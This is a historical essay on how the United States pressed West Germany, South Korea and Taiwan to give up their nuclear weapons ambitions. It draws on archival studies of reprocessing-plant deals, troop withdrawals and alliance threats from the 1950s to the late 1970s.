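Gerzhoy dates West Germany's pursuit of nuclear weapons to 1954–1969 and argues that reassurance could not have ended it. However many troops the United States sent, West Germany could never be sure that American protection would last, so it had reason to want its own weapons. He argues that West Germany gave in because the United States threatened to abandon it and promised continued protection if it complied. West Germany depended too heavily on American forces to risk losing them.

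Rostow's warning to Barzel is central to this argument. Gerzhoy holds that West German leaders afterwards faced "unsustainable pressure" to sign. He also points to Kiesinger, who moved during 1967 from attacking the treaty in public to telling the Americans privately that he would not obstruct it. Kennedy's remark about hauling out also supports Gerzhoy's argument, since it shows that a president was prepared to think in these terms.

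Lanoszka answers that Bonn had decided against an independent nuclear force by 1968, so Rostow was warning against something Bonn did not plan to do. Barzel apparently left the threat out of the memorandum he wrote for Kiesinger about the meeting. Kiesinger's earlier hostility may have been a bargaining position that he could soften once he had won concessions. Jonas Schneider also challenged Gerzhoy's account in a published exchange, *The United States and West Germany's Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (Schneider and Gerzhoy 2016). Citing Schneider and Lahti, Lanoszka says that Johnson's administration chose "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion" over harsher methods.

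Rostow's own words are also ambiguous. He described what would follow if West Germany built a bomb, but did not say that the United States would leave. The danger of being "destroyed" presumably came from the Soviet Union, which might have attacked after the alliance had broken up and before a small German arsenal was ready. French officials had described a similar danger in 1963, and a West German government could have reached that conclusion on its own.

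The strongest German evidence for American influence comes from remarks by Egon Bahr, Brandt's closest adviser, and Kiesinger, neither of whom mentioned a specific threat. In mid-1968 Bahr concluded that West Germany could not hold out against pressure from both East and West. He feared isolation from the other allies, but thought that "straining our relationship with our protector, the United States, is much more serious". Kiesinger said in 1969 that "there is of course nothing you can do against a superpower" and that the country would have to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both men were reasoning from dependence, as Gerzhoy would expect, and Lanoszka accepts their remarks as signs of a diffuse pressure that limited what Bonn could do.

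The documents support Gerzhoy's account of that dependence more than his account of the threats. Kennedy made his clearest nuclear threat to a British minister, his warning to Knappstein concerned the treaty with France, and Rostow's warning may never have reached the chancellor. Bonn signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty twenty-one months after Rostow spoke, under a different government and when Washington was applying little pressure. Lanoszka's reading fits this timing better, but it explains less well why even Kiesinger, who disliked the treaty and led the government for almost three years, thought in the end that he could not refuse it.

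How much American threats could have prevented also depends on what Bonn wanted. It came closest to a weapons programme in its talks with France and Italy, which de Gaulle ended. After that, West German governments mostly sought a share in decisions about American weapons, equality with Britain and France, and freedom to reconsider later. Miller, who finds Gerzhoy's account largely convincing, asks which assurances an ally needs for threats to work, since troops and consultation alone did not seem to be enough while the MLF was collapsing. Bonn eventually accepted less than the MLF would have given it: a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, American warheads for its forces in wartime, and a nuclear fuel industry that could have supplied a bomb.

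## South Korea, 1970–1982: the cancelled French plant and Carter's troop withdrawal

South Korea was much further from a bomb than West Germany. In the early 1970s it had two small American research reactors and a nuclear power station under construction, but no way to separate plutonium. It had to buy the missing equipment from Western companies, so American officials could hope to stop a weapons programme by blocking a sale, which was not an option with West Germany.

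### Nixon's troop cut and Project 890

In early 1970 President Richard Nixon's administration decided to withdraw an army division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. President Park Chung-hee, a general who had taken power in a coup in 1961, objected strongly, especially because South Korean soldiers were fighting alongside the Americans in Vietnam. The division left in 1971 anyway. In *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, Burr (2017) quotes the historian Se Young Jang, who calls Nixon's decision "a major catalyst" of Park's turn to nuclear weapons.

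Park had other reasons to doubt the Americans. In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided the Blue House, his official residence, and within days North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, an American spy ship. Washington spent most of a year negotiating the crew's release. When North Korea shot down an American spy plane in 1969, Nixon prepared for massive retaliation but took no military action. He opened relations with China in 1971 without consulting Seoul. In February 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the South Korean foreign minister that his country basically needed to build up its own forces and rely on itself.

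*Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011) ranks the US opening to China first among Park's motives, ahead of the troop cut. The ranking is hard to settle because South Korean records of Park's decisions may not exist, and historians depend on interviews and American documents. Both accounts describe a fear of abandonment. The collapse of South Vietnam in April 1975 may have hardened Park's resolve, but it cannot have started the programme, because South Korea had already signed a contract for a reprocessing plant by then.

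The weapons programme was called Project 890. Hayes and colleagues base their account largely on a CIA report of June 1978. According to that report, South Korean ministers discussed nuclear weapons as early as 1969, and in 1972 one physicist began design work with help from an explosives technician. Park authorised an organised design effort in December 1974. Burr dates the start of the project to the early 1970s, which fits the physicist's work better than the organised effort.

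By 1975 the military's Agency for Defense Development had separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. About fifty people worked on the nuclear warhead. The missile team, which was trying to turn an American anti-aircraft missile into one that could hit Pyongyang and beyond, had more than 250 members by mid-1976. CIA analysts wrote that the warhead group "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence". They also found that nobody in Seoul had written a study of the case for and against nuclear weapons.

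### What South Korea tried to buy

Under a 1956 agreement, South Korea could not reprocess fuel from American reactors without Washington's consent. It could avoid this restriction by getting a reactor and a reprocessing plant from other countries. In January 1972, South Korea approached two American companies and a Japanese one for reprocessing technology, and Washington objected (Choi and Lee 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*). The search continued in May, when a delegation of scientists went to France (chronology in Ostermann and Person 2011, *After Détente*).

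The French talks went slowly. In October 1974 the two sides exchanged a memorandum in which France's Atomic Energy Commission, the state body that handled nuclear exports, agreed to supply the technology. The memorandum was not legally binding, and Choi and Lee suspect the French chose this form with American objections in mind. On 12 April 1975 South Korea signed a contract for the plant with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles. South Korea was also negotiating with Belgium for a small fuel plant that could have separated enough plutonium for about one bomb a year.

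South Korea wanted two kinds of heavy-water reactor from Canada. The NRX was a research reactor of the type that had made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The CANDU was a power reactor that runs on natural uranium, so its owner does not depend on a foreign enrichment plant. Operators can also refuel a CANDU while it is running. This makes it easier to remove fuel after a short time, when its plutonium is better suited to weapons, and harder for inspectors to track the fuel than in a reactor refueled only during shutdowns.

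### What American intelligence knew

In July 1974 the American ambassador, Philip Habib, reported a "visceral feeling" in his embassy that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted the country to eventually be able to make nuclear weapons. He based this on the planners' more independent attitude to defence and their growing doubts about the American commitment. A South Korean diplomat had also told the embassy that the defence ministry and the Korean intelligence agency opposed ratifying the NPT.

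In November Kissinger, by then secretary of state, received a special report from his staff. According to Burr, it stated that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. He had also told an industrial conference that he wanted long-range missiles to retaliate against the North. By the report's own estimate, South Korea could have a weapon by 1980, three years after Park's deadline, if it broke international safeguards. Later that month a French diplomat confirmed to the Americans that France was negotiating to sell Seoul a reprocessing plant.

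Analysts from several agencies were more sceptical in a CIA study of 24 January 1975, *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development*, which the agency released only in October 2024, with many passages blacked out. They did not believe that South Korea could produce a nuclear device in less than ten years. They thought technology would be the most serious constraint, even with some foreign help. Money was a smaller obstacle, since a small programme would cost around $200 million over a decade and the defence budget for 1975 alone was about $1 billion.

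The two estimates probably differ because they assume different routes. To meet the 1980 date, Seoul would have had to misuse plants and reactors that were under inspection. The analysts writing in January concentrated on a slower route, in which South Korea would learn from a Canadian reactor and then build a copy that inspectors had no right to enter. In their example, the copy would be ready in 1987.

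In a January study, analysts estimated that South Korea would need at least ten years to build a nuclear device. In March the State Department told its embassy in Seoul that, according to the study, South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to deliver them "within 10 years", treating the analysts' minimum as a maximum. The department concluded that it should discourage the programme and prevent South Korea from getting sensitive technology.

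### Working on the sellers

The new ambassador, Richard Sneider, agreed with the aim but advised against "pussy-footing" and recommended a "direct, early, and firm" approach to Park's government. The State Department wanted to establish its legal rights and talk to Canada and France first. Sneider did not ask South Korean ministers to cancel the French plant until that summer.

Canada had its own reasons to help after India's test, and its parliament was asking questions. It dropped the talks on the NRX at Washington's request, and it made ratification of the NPT a condition of selling the CANDU. South Korea ratified in the spring of 1975. Canadian diplomats told the American embassy that Park had decided to ratify "largely because of Canadian pressure", though Sneider had been pressing for it too. Canada also obtained a veto over reprocessing fuel from its reactors.

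Washington then claimed the same veto over fuel from American reactors. Seoul accepted this in July, though Kissinger's staff called the claim a "tortured interpretation" of the existing agreement. The two vetoes covered the fuel from every power reactor South Korea had ordered, so the French plant would have very little to process if Park's government honoured its agreements.

France was also willing to let South Korea cancel, provided somebody reimbursed the company. Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative on the IAEA's board, told the Americans that there was not much money in reprocessing sales. Lodal and Elliott, two of Kissinger's aides, put the cost of reimbursement at $4 million in a July 1975 memorandum, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*. They could find no reasonable way for Washington to pay it, because Congress would think the administration was "buying them off".

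Lodal and Elliott wrote that Seoul could probably be talked out of the plant, but its "basic incentives" to develop nuclear weapons would remain, and it could later find another supplier or build a plant itself. According to Burr, they also complained that the State Department had addressed neither South Korea's wish for long-term nuclear guarantees nor the American inability to provide them. State Department officials suspected that Kissinger was hesitating because he thought the plan put too much pressure on an already nervous ally.

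Park himself had linked nuclear weapons to American protection, telling the Washington Post in an interview published on 12 June 1975 that if the American nuclear umbrella were removed, "we have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves". He had apparently said something similar to one Canadian minister but assured another that South Korea did not want nuclear weapons.

Washington tried to reassure Park. In late August James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, visited Seoul. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Memoranda of Conversations between James R. Schlesinger and Park Chung Hee* (1975) show that Park asked the United States to keep its forces at their present level until he had completed a five-year plan to strengthen his army. Schlesinger replied that he foresaw no basic changes over those five years. He expected President Gerald Ford to win the next election,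 and thought the Democrats were unlikely to end American support if Ford lost.

### Seoul refuses

On 8 September, Acting Foreign Minister Lho Shin-yong rejected the American request to cancel the plant. He told Sneider that the plant was only for "study and research purposes", that Japan was doing the same although it had not even ratified the NPT, and that South Korea would lose credibility with France if it backed out. Sneider answered that Seoul was endangering an American loan for its second power reactor, Kori-2, and possibly future American support for its nuclear energy programme.

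The South Koreans' best argument was that Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France and Washington had not tried to stop it. Choe Hyung-sup, the science minister, took the American demand to mean that Washington did not trust his country. Sneider reported that the unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw" and thought the United States might have to confront Park directly.

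The South Koreans also offered to let American inspectors into the plant. Myron Kratzer, a senior State Department official, replied that Washington's main concern was having a "plutonium facility physically present" in South Korea at all, not the quality of the inspections. Even with inspections, Park could leave the NPT and keep the plant.

In October Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, raised the matter with South Korea's ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon. Hahm argued that the plant was too small to produce material for weapons. The Americans answered that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation. That was enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, and two and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and said that if Washington insisted, it "might be necessary" for Seoul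 to cancel the plant.

His government did not agree. On 23 October Lho told Sneider that cancelling the contract would be impossible "at this stage". When Lho brought up Japan again, Sneider replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and that China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would all react to a plutonium plant in the South.

### The choices in November

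On 18 November Habib, now the State Department's senior official for East Asia, and Winston Lord, its head of policy planning, asked Kissinger what to do next. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, set out five courses:

- accept the plant, but with American access and limits on how much plutonium South Korea could accumulate;
- ask Park to delay it for two or three years, while hinting that Washington understood his interest in having nuclear weapons one day;
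- ask for a five-year delay without that hint;
- press harder for cancellation, with help from Canada and France;
- press harder and also ask France to consider cancelling the sale itself.

Sneider had proposed the short delay with the hint. In March he had wanted firmness, but after two refusals he looked for something Park could accept. He wanted to talk to Park about Park's long-term fears, including the possible loss of American nuclear protection. Habib and Lord rejected the idea. They thought it would seem to condone a Korean bomb and leave the United States open to blackmail whenever it wanted to withdraw troops. They saw a similar danger in accepting the plant. If only an American military presence kept Seoul from misusing the plutonium, the United States might never be able to bring its forces home.

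American officials disagreed about what Park was doing. The State Department's East Asia bureau and intelligence analysts were convinced that he wanted a weapon, or at least the ability to make one at short notice. Kratzer's office, the bureau for scientific affairs, thought he might not have decided and that South Korea might be hedging. It also doubted how far Washington could legitimately press an NPT member to give up a small plant that the treaty allowed. Habib and Lord answered that the plant was essential whether South Korea was building a weapon or hedging.

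They recommended more pressure because they detected "an element of bluff" in Seoul's position. They thought the South Koreans expected Washington to give in eventually. But time was short because French and South Korean officials were discussing the sale of two French power reactors, which would have given South Korea fuel not subject to American and Canadian vetoes and made American loans less important. On 2 December, while travelling in China with Ford, Kissinger approved an approach to the South Korean prime minister, and to Park if that failed.

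### The cancellation of January 1976

The approaches began within days. Habib went to Seoul, and in Washington the acting secretary of state called in Hahm again, according to a cable from the US Department of State (1975). Records of some of the most important December conversations were still closed when Burr assembled his collection in 2017.

Meanwhile, the French project was running late. From 10 to 12 December, an official of South Korea's atomic energy institute met in Japan with a representative of the French company and asked why. According to the official's report, which Choi and Lee found, the representative answered that President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was withholding approval because he was not sure that South Korea's purposes were peaceful. Seoul sent new assurances, but Giscard still did not approve the project.

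South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976. According to the summary of the record in History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, Kissinger and Canada's foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, discussed the result on 24 January and agreed that they had delivered a "knockout blow".

Choi and Lee argue that South Korea abandoned the plant once it became clear that France would not deliver it. They attribute Giscard's refusal to separate negotiations in which France sought American help with ballistic missiles and an advanced American computer for its own nuclear forces, which gave him reason to cooperate on exports. He preferred that Seoul cancel the contract, because cancelling it himself under American pressure would have angered the Gaullists in his government.

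The dates fit Choi and Lee's argument well. Seoul had resisted American pressure since the summer and changed its position within weeks of learning that Giscard was holding up the project. But the French delay cannot be separated from American pressure. Giscard could delay indefinitely partly because the United States was pushing the South Koreans to cancel the project themselves, and Washington's December warnings arrived in the same weeks. Choi and Lee do not dispute that the American role was essential.

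### What Washington threatened

American officials clearly threatened to withhold money for reactors. In talking points drafted for Seoul, Habib and Lord warned that, if the plant went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2. The loss would have been serious for South Korea, which planned to get between 25 and 40 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power and expected its reactors to save about $250 million a year in oil imports. The threat was credible because the responsible committees in Congress had already indicated that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless Seoul cancelled the plant.

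The Americans also threatened to cut off future nuclear cooperation between the two governments, including training and technology. But Habib and Lord ruled out breaking existing fuel supply contracts or ending all private nuclear trade.

They also ruled out "threats to our political and security relationship". The plan that Kissinger approved therefore contained no conditional threat to withdraw protection, but the talking points came close to one. They included a warning that if people believed South Korea could separate plutonium on its own, this "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". An American diplomat could present that as a prediction about opinion in Congress, but a South Korean minister with American troops between Seoul and the border might well have heard a threat. Hahm had already cautioned his government about the wider risks to relations with Washington.

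Hayes and colleagues go further, writing that the United States threatened to rupture the alliance and that American officials told their senior South Korean counterparts directly that the weapons programme endangered it. Schlesinger's meeting with Park in August 1975 was one obvious occasion for such a warning. In the released record, Schlesinger says that South Korea's membership of the NPT had avoided a very serious political problem in the United States, and Park promises to honour the treaty. The released text contains no threat to the alliance, but censors removed most of the rest of the nuclear discussion, so Schlesinger could have made one.

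In the bluntest reported warning, Donald Rumsfeld, who succeeded Schlesinger, reportedly told the South Koreans in May 1976 that Washington would review its whole relationship with them if Park kept trying to get a reprocessing plant. The source is an interview published nineteen years later, in the August 1995 issue of the South Korean magazine Monthly Chosun, which is much weaker evidence than a record made at the time. The warning is plausible, since Seoul had apparently not finished formally cancelling the French contract by May. But it came four months after South Korea gave up the plant, so it cannot explain that decision. At most it helps explain why Park later suspended the whole weapons programme.

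### Coercion or a bargain

Park suspended Project 890 in December 1976, eleven months after he gave up the French plant. Many scholars credit American pressure for both decisions. Choi and Lee partly agree with a different view in the recent literature, that Park knew he was unlikely to get a bomb against American opposition and used the programme to extract what he could before abandoning it.

Several facts support this second view. Park discussed the programme with the Washington Post, which he would probably not have done if he had just wanted a secret weapon. He tied the programme to the American nuclear umbrella, showing Washington what he wanted in exchange. According to Choi and Lee, his government signalled that it was willing to stop, then delayed formally stopping while it discussed compensation. Its negotiations with France made the threat to go ahead more believable.

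But Park gained little. If he was using the programme to bargain, he mostly got things that the Americans had threatened to take away. American and South Korean officials met in February and June 1976 to discuss more nuclear assistance, but they did not go on to revise their nuclear agreement. Park kept his chance of the Kori-2 credits, which Washington had been ready to request before the dispute. Schlesinger's assurance about troop levels was more valuable, but he gave it before Seoul's first formal refusal, and Seoul refused anyway.

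American reassurance may have mattered more to the decision of December 1976. Hayes and colleagues think it was the main reason Park was willing to back down. They cite Schlesinger's visit, a new American war plan for a short offensive northwards and, above all, the American response to an incident at Panmunjom, in the demilitarised zone. On 18 August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers there in a quarrel over a poplar tree. The United States sent warships and flew B-52 bombers towards the North each day while a team of soldiers cut the tree down. Park had watched Washington do little in 1968 and 1969, and this response exceeded his expectations.

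In the same account, CIA analysts also wrote that poor results at the Agency for Defense Development, and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb, strongly influenced Park's willingness to suspend the project. The warhead team had made little progress and now had no prospect of getting plutonium. Pressure and the French delay best explain the loss of the plant. By the end of 1976, Park needed much less persuasion to stop the rest of the project, and it is hard to separate the effect of the show of force from that of the warnings and the laboratory failures.

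### Carter's plan to withdraw

Within weeks of the suspension, Park lost much of the reassurance. Jimmy Carter had promised during his campaign to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. On 26 January 1977, six days after taking office, he ordered a plan for removing the American nuclear weapons there, and in March he announced that the ground combat forces would leave over four to five years. The United States would keep its air and naval forces in the country and maintain the treaty.

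Carter decided to withdraw troops from South Korea because he disliked Park's treatment of his opponents and wanted fewer American soldiers abroad, not to punish the country for its nuclear work. That was little comfort to Park, who had just given up a weapons programme and was losing American troops anyway, as West Germany had lost some in 1967.

Carter's withdrawal plan revived the nuclear weapons programme to some extent, as would be expected if fear of abandonment had driven it. In May 1977 South Korean officials and newspapers began to discuss nuclear weapons openly, and in September Park let the missile programme start again. CIA analysts believed the public discussion was meant partly to reassure South Koreans, and it may also have been aimed at Carter.

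The nuclear work did not recover in the same way. In their June 1978 report, CIA analysts said a "careful search of all available information" had found no evidence that South Korea was designing a nuclear weapon, making parts for one or stockpiling material. They also found no current effort to acquire an enrichment or reprocessing plant. At American insistence, Seoul had limited its nuclear fuel institute to testing used fuel rods, and the institute's researchers were concentrating on ordinary reactor fuel.

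The analysts did find hedging among South Korean researchers, who thought they could follow American wishes and still "keep Seoul's nuclear option open" through work on high explosives, missiles and the fuel cycle. Some of Park's staff compared their country with Israel, which received American military aid although Washington suspected it of developing nuclear weapons. They expected the United States to eventually tolerate a South Korean capability too. The analysts judged that Seoul's future decisions would depend most on how reliable it thought the American commitment was and how imminent it thought a North Korean attack was.

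The years after 1977 only partly support the idea that American troops keep allies from wanting nuclear weapons. Consistent with that idea, Park's government became more interested in nuclear weapons when Carter announced the withdrawal. But it did not resume trying to build a bomb, and the obstacles it had faced in 1976 are enough to explain why. France and Canada would no longer sell it what it needed, and it still depended on American credits and fuel. The test was also incomplete, because most of the troops never left.

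Carter met opposition from Park, Congress, the army and many of his advisers. History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted* describes a tense summit in Seoul in June 1979, at which Park answered criticism of his repression by asking Carter to imagine dozens of Soviet divisions in Baltimore. New intelligence had also shown that the North Korean army was considerably larger than American analysts had believed. In July, after only about 3,000 troops had left, Carter suspended the withdrawal of combat forces until at least 1981. His stated reason was the military balance, and there is little sign that he changed course mainly to prevent a South Korean bomb.

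### After Park

On 26 October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot Park dead at dinner. Many South Koreans came to believe that the CIA had arranged the killing to stop his nuclear plans. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the 1978 report in which the CIA was not greatly alarmed by the programme.

General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power over the following months, had more to gain from Washington's approval than from a bomb. His government merged the nuclear fuel institute into the main research institute, took the word "atomic" out of its name and cut back the missile programme. In February 1981 President Ronald Reagan received Chun at the White House and told him that the United States had no plans to withdraw its ground combat forces. Chun thus got the assurance Park had wanted and recognition for his own government, so close together that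 it is difficult to say which mattered more.

Some undeclared nuclear work took place even after Reagan promised in 1981 to keep US troops in South Korea. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had carried out experiments that it should have declared. In 1982 a team in Seoul had irradiated a small amount of uranium in a research reactor and separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium from it, less than a ten-thousandth of a "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Inspectors did not learn of this experiment for more than two decades. In 2000 other scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA's board called the failures to report a matter of serious concern, but noted that the quantities were small and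 that there was no sign of the experiments continuing.

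## Taiwan, 1964–1988: pressure on an ally whose defence treaty was ending

Taiwan promised the United States in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978 to stay away from the technology for making bomb material, but by 1987 it was secretly building a plant to separate plutonium. The United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan by then, yet early in 1988 American officials made Taiwan abandon the plant and shut down the reactor that would have supplied it.

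### China's bomb and Nixon's opening to Beijing

The Republic of China lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and survived on Taiwan. Its president, Chiang Kai-shek, wanted nuclear weapons early on. According to *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, a Thinking Taiwan essay by the former State Department official Mike Weber, Washington refused in 1958 to arm his forces with them. Chiang's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, later told the legislature that Taiwan had begun its own research that year.

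China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, led Taiwan to turn its nuclear research into a weapons project. American officials who dealt with Chiang days later noted an "intense feeling of frustration and anxiety". He told them that Taiwan could be "wiped out in one attack", and they described him as "obsessed" with the idea that American weapons would not deter one. On an island that small, American retaliation might come too late to save anyone even if the United States kept its word, and Chiang was not yet accusing the Americans of disloyalty.

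The military's Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology drew up the Hsin Chu Program. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it included plants to make heavy water and separate plutonium, and a heavy-water reactor, which would not have needed enriched fuel from abroad. The defence ministry put the cost at $140 million.

Washington heard about the project in June 1966, when a history professor with friends in the security services told the American embassy that Chiang himself was behind it. The embassy wanted to block the sale of a 50-megawatt reactor by the West German company Siemens. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999) shows that the State Department refused because it could not in good faith oppose a sale that came with international inspection. The deal failed anyway. Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, apparently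 persuaded him that the military's plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with the United States.

Chiang's doubts about American protection grew after 1969. The US Navy withdrew its destroyers from the Taiwan Strait that year, and in 1970 Washington cut military aid from $30 million to $7 million a year. In February 1972 President Richard Nixon went to Beijing and promised a "progressive reduction" of American forces on Taiwan. Troop numbers fell from about 8,000 to 4,619 in 1974 and fewer than 1,000 by 1977. The last American nuclear weapons left the island in 1974.

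American presidents also stopped offering reassurance. In September 1974 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo wrote to President Gerald Ford, hoping he would reaffirm the defence treaty. Henry Kissinger and other advisers favoured "conditioning the ROC leadership" to the new China policy, and Ford replied with only a general commitment to Taiwan's security. When Chiang tried again a year later, Ford offered a "prudent regard for the vital interests of your people". In the same months the US defence secretary told Park Chung-hee in Seoul that he foresaw no basic changes in American forces in South Korea.

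### The Canadian reactor and the 1972 estimate

In 1969 Taiwan's Institute for Nuclear Energy Research (INER) bought a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada, of the type that later made the plutonium for India's nuclear test. INER looked civilian but shared a guarded site with the Chungshan Institute. The reactor started up in April 1973. American diplomats reported that Taiwan treated it as a military secret and that an admiral controlled it.

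INER also built a small reprocessing laboratory, a plutonium chemistry laboratory and a fuel plant, using equipment from the United States, France, Germany and elsewhere. The fuel plant could make twice as much fuel as the reactor needed. Taiwan could have used the surplus for a weapons programme, because inspectors who tracked only declared fuel would not have noticed if plutonium was extracted from undeclared rods. In 1969, Taiwan tried to buy a reprocessing plant from the United States, but the Nixon administration vetoed the sale.

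In November 1972, at the State Department's request, the CIA produced an estimate of Taiwan's nuclear prospects (summarised in Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). The analysts believed that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a nuclear device. They calculated that the Canadian reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but thought Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978.

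The analysts nevertheless doubted that Taiwan would test a device or build up a stockpile, because a bomb might provoke Beijing instead of deterring it and would alienate Japan and the United States. They expected Taiwan to "keep its weapons option open", which amounts to hedging. Later evidence about the programme fits this forecast well.

### Two attempts to buy a plant, 1972–1973

Within days of the CIA's estimate, a West German diplomat told the State Department that a German company was discussing a reprocessing plant with Taiwan. American officials said the plant would be uneconomic and hard for the IAEA to inspect, since Beijing had taken China's seat at the United Nations in 1971 and the agency was under pressure to cut its contacts with Taiwan. They avoided accusing Taiwan of wanting a bomb and offered to support reprocessing its spent fuel abroad.

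A Taiwanese official described the plant as small, but the State Department had information that it could process fifty tons of fuel a year. In January 1973 the American ambassador warned Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan that buying it could endanger Taiwan's nuclear power industry. The American ambassador in Bonn pressed the West German foreign ministry, which got the company, Uhde, to back out. On 8 February, a day after the Bonn embassy reported this, Shen announced that Taiwan had decided not to buy the plant. Taiwan gave up the purchase when the seller was no longer willing, as South Korea did with a French plant three years later.

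By October Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies. In November the State Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission sent a study team to visit nuclear sites and deliver a warning. The team had picked up hints that some Taiwanese officials wanted a reprocessing plant to keep a military option open. It told Shen that Taiwan had to "remove any ambiguity" or risk losing American nuclear cooperation.

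Shen replied that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of a reprocessing plant and would not be so foolish as to risk losing American help. William Gleysteen, the embassy's deputy head and a member of the team, wrote afterwards that he could not "guarantee" that no Taiwanese would nudge the government back towards weapons work. He advised Washington to raise the matter directly with Chiang Ching-kuo if that happened.

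### The promise of September 1976

In the summer of 1976, American embassies in Europe reported that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant, this time with a Dutch company. Rudolf Rometsch, head of safeguards at the IAEA, had inspected INER and left worried that it might be reprocessing in secret. When the Washington Post reported the suspicion in late August, Shen complained of "wild reports". He denied that Taiwan was building weapons but worded his denial about reprocessing more carefully.

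The State Department believed it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret Taiwanese effort to obtain reprocessing technology. In September the ambassador, Leonard Unger, demanded that Taiwan do no reprocessing at all on the island. According to Thinking Taiwan, the Americans this time warned of harm not only to nuclear cooperation but also to the wider relationship, including security relations. Kissinger's officials had ruled out such a threat against South Korea the previous winter.

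Within days, on 12 September, Taiwan's government promised in a note that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Chiang Ching-kuo, the island's real leader since his father's death in 1975, then gave Unger the same assurance in person, after what Unger took to be an attempt to avoid the issue. His cabinet followed with a public declaration.

American senators seemed satisfied. Senator Clifford Case said that "we've ridden the ROC quite hard on this one". The State Department was less trusting and had told Unger not to express satisfaction with any promise. In October Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme. Unger thought resident experts might look like a criticism of the IAEA, but he used the offer to propose regular visits by American teams.

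Washington's threat to security relations resembles the conditional threats of withdrawal in Gerzhoy's account of West Germany, but Washington could not also promise to keep the treaty if Taiwan complied, because it was preparing to recognise Beijing. Early in 1977 Unger reminded Washington that Taiwan's nuclear conduct would probably depend on how secure it felt after the break in diplomatic relations.

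### The secret agreement of 1977

Less than four months after Chiang's promise, the State Department learned that INER was still in touch with the Dutch company. In January 1977 an American team inspected INER's heavy-water work and its "hot laboratory", which could produce small quantities of plutonium, and explained that Washington now took a stricter view of such research. INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". Unger thought the team's findings confirmed that Taiwan had apparently decided to acquire the means to make a nuclear explosive.

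At about the same time, an inspector, probably from the IAEA, found that the Canadian reactor's spent-fuel pond had an exit the agency's safeguards did not cover. Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, writes that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide the exit. Someone could have taken fuel out through it for secret reprocessing, though the inspectors found no sign that anyone had.

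Chiang added to the suspicion by stating that Taiwan had a "nuclear weapons capability" but did not intend to make weapons. Unger objected, and Chiang agreed to say no more about it. Then, in March, President Jimmy Carter's administration demanded that Taiwan redirect its entire nuclear research programme. It wanted Taiwan to:

- place all its nuclear facilities and materials, present and future, under its cooperation agreement with the United States;
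- end all work leading to material usable in weapons, including enrichment and heavy-water production;
- suspend the Canadian reactor until the two governments had agreed on its spent fuel, safeguards and research;
- send all its plutonium to the United States;
- avoid anything that, after consultation, Washington judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

The State Department supplied a draft of the reply it wanted, and Chiang accepted the main demands in April. According to Burr, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told the president that the attempt to "crack down" had worked. Taiwan cancelled the Dutch deal, closed the hot laboratory and stopped the reactor. Most of INER's officials were told that the reactor had stopped for routine maintenance. Unger called Taiwan's response an "honest, albeit reluctant" effort to comply.

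In December the State Department set out its terms for restarting the reactor in an aide-memoire, *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977). Taiwan would ship all the spent fuel, at its own expense, to a place the Americans chose. Until then, workers watched by the IAEA would move fuel from the pond into sealed dry storage often enough to leave no more than about fifty fuel elements, a quarter of the reactor's core, in the water. Taiwan would also help develop low-enriched fuel, which would leave less plutonium in the spent fuel, and convert the reactor if the new fuel proved feasible. Taiwan could use natural uranium for up to two more years. American inspectors would keep "unlimited access" to all of its nuclear facilities.

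The two governments kept these terms secret. Lanoszka writes that Washington acted quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. Burr suggests that secrecy also made it easier for Chiang to give way, because he had less reason to worry about public opinion.

### Lasers and Chiang's complaint, 1978

In July 1978 another American team visited the Chungshan Institute. Its director, General Tang, had not wanted the team to come and did not support his government's statements against nuclear weapons work. The Americans learned of research related to laser isotope separation, which can enrich uranium. They could not rule out similar work elsewhere.

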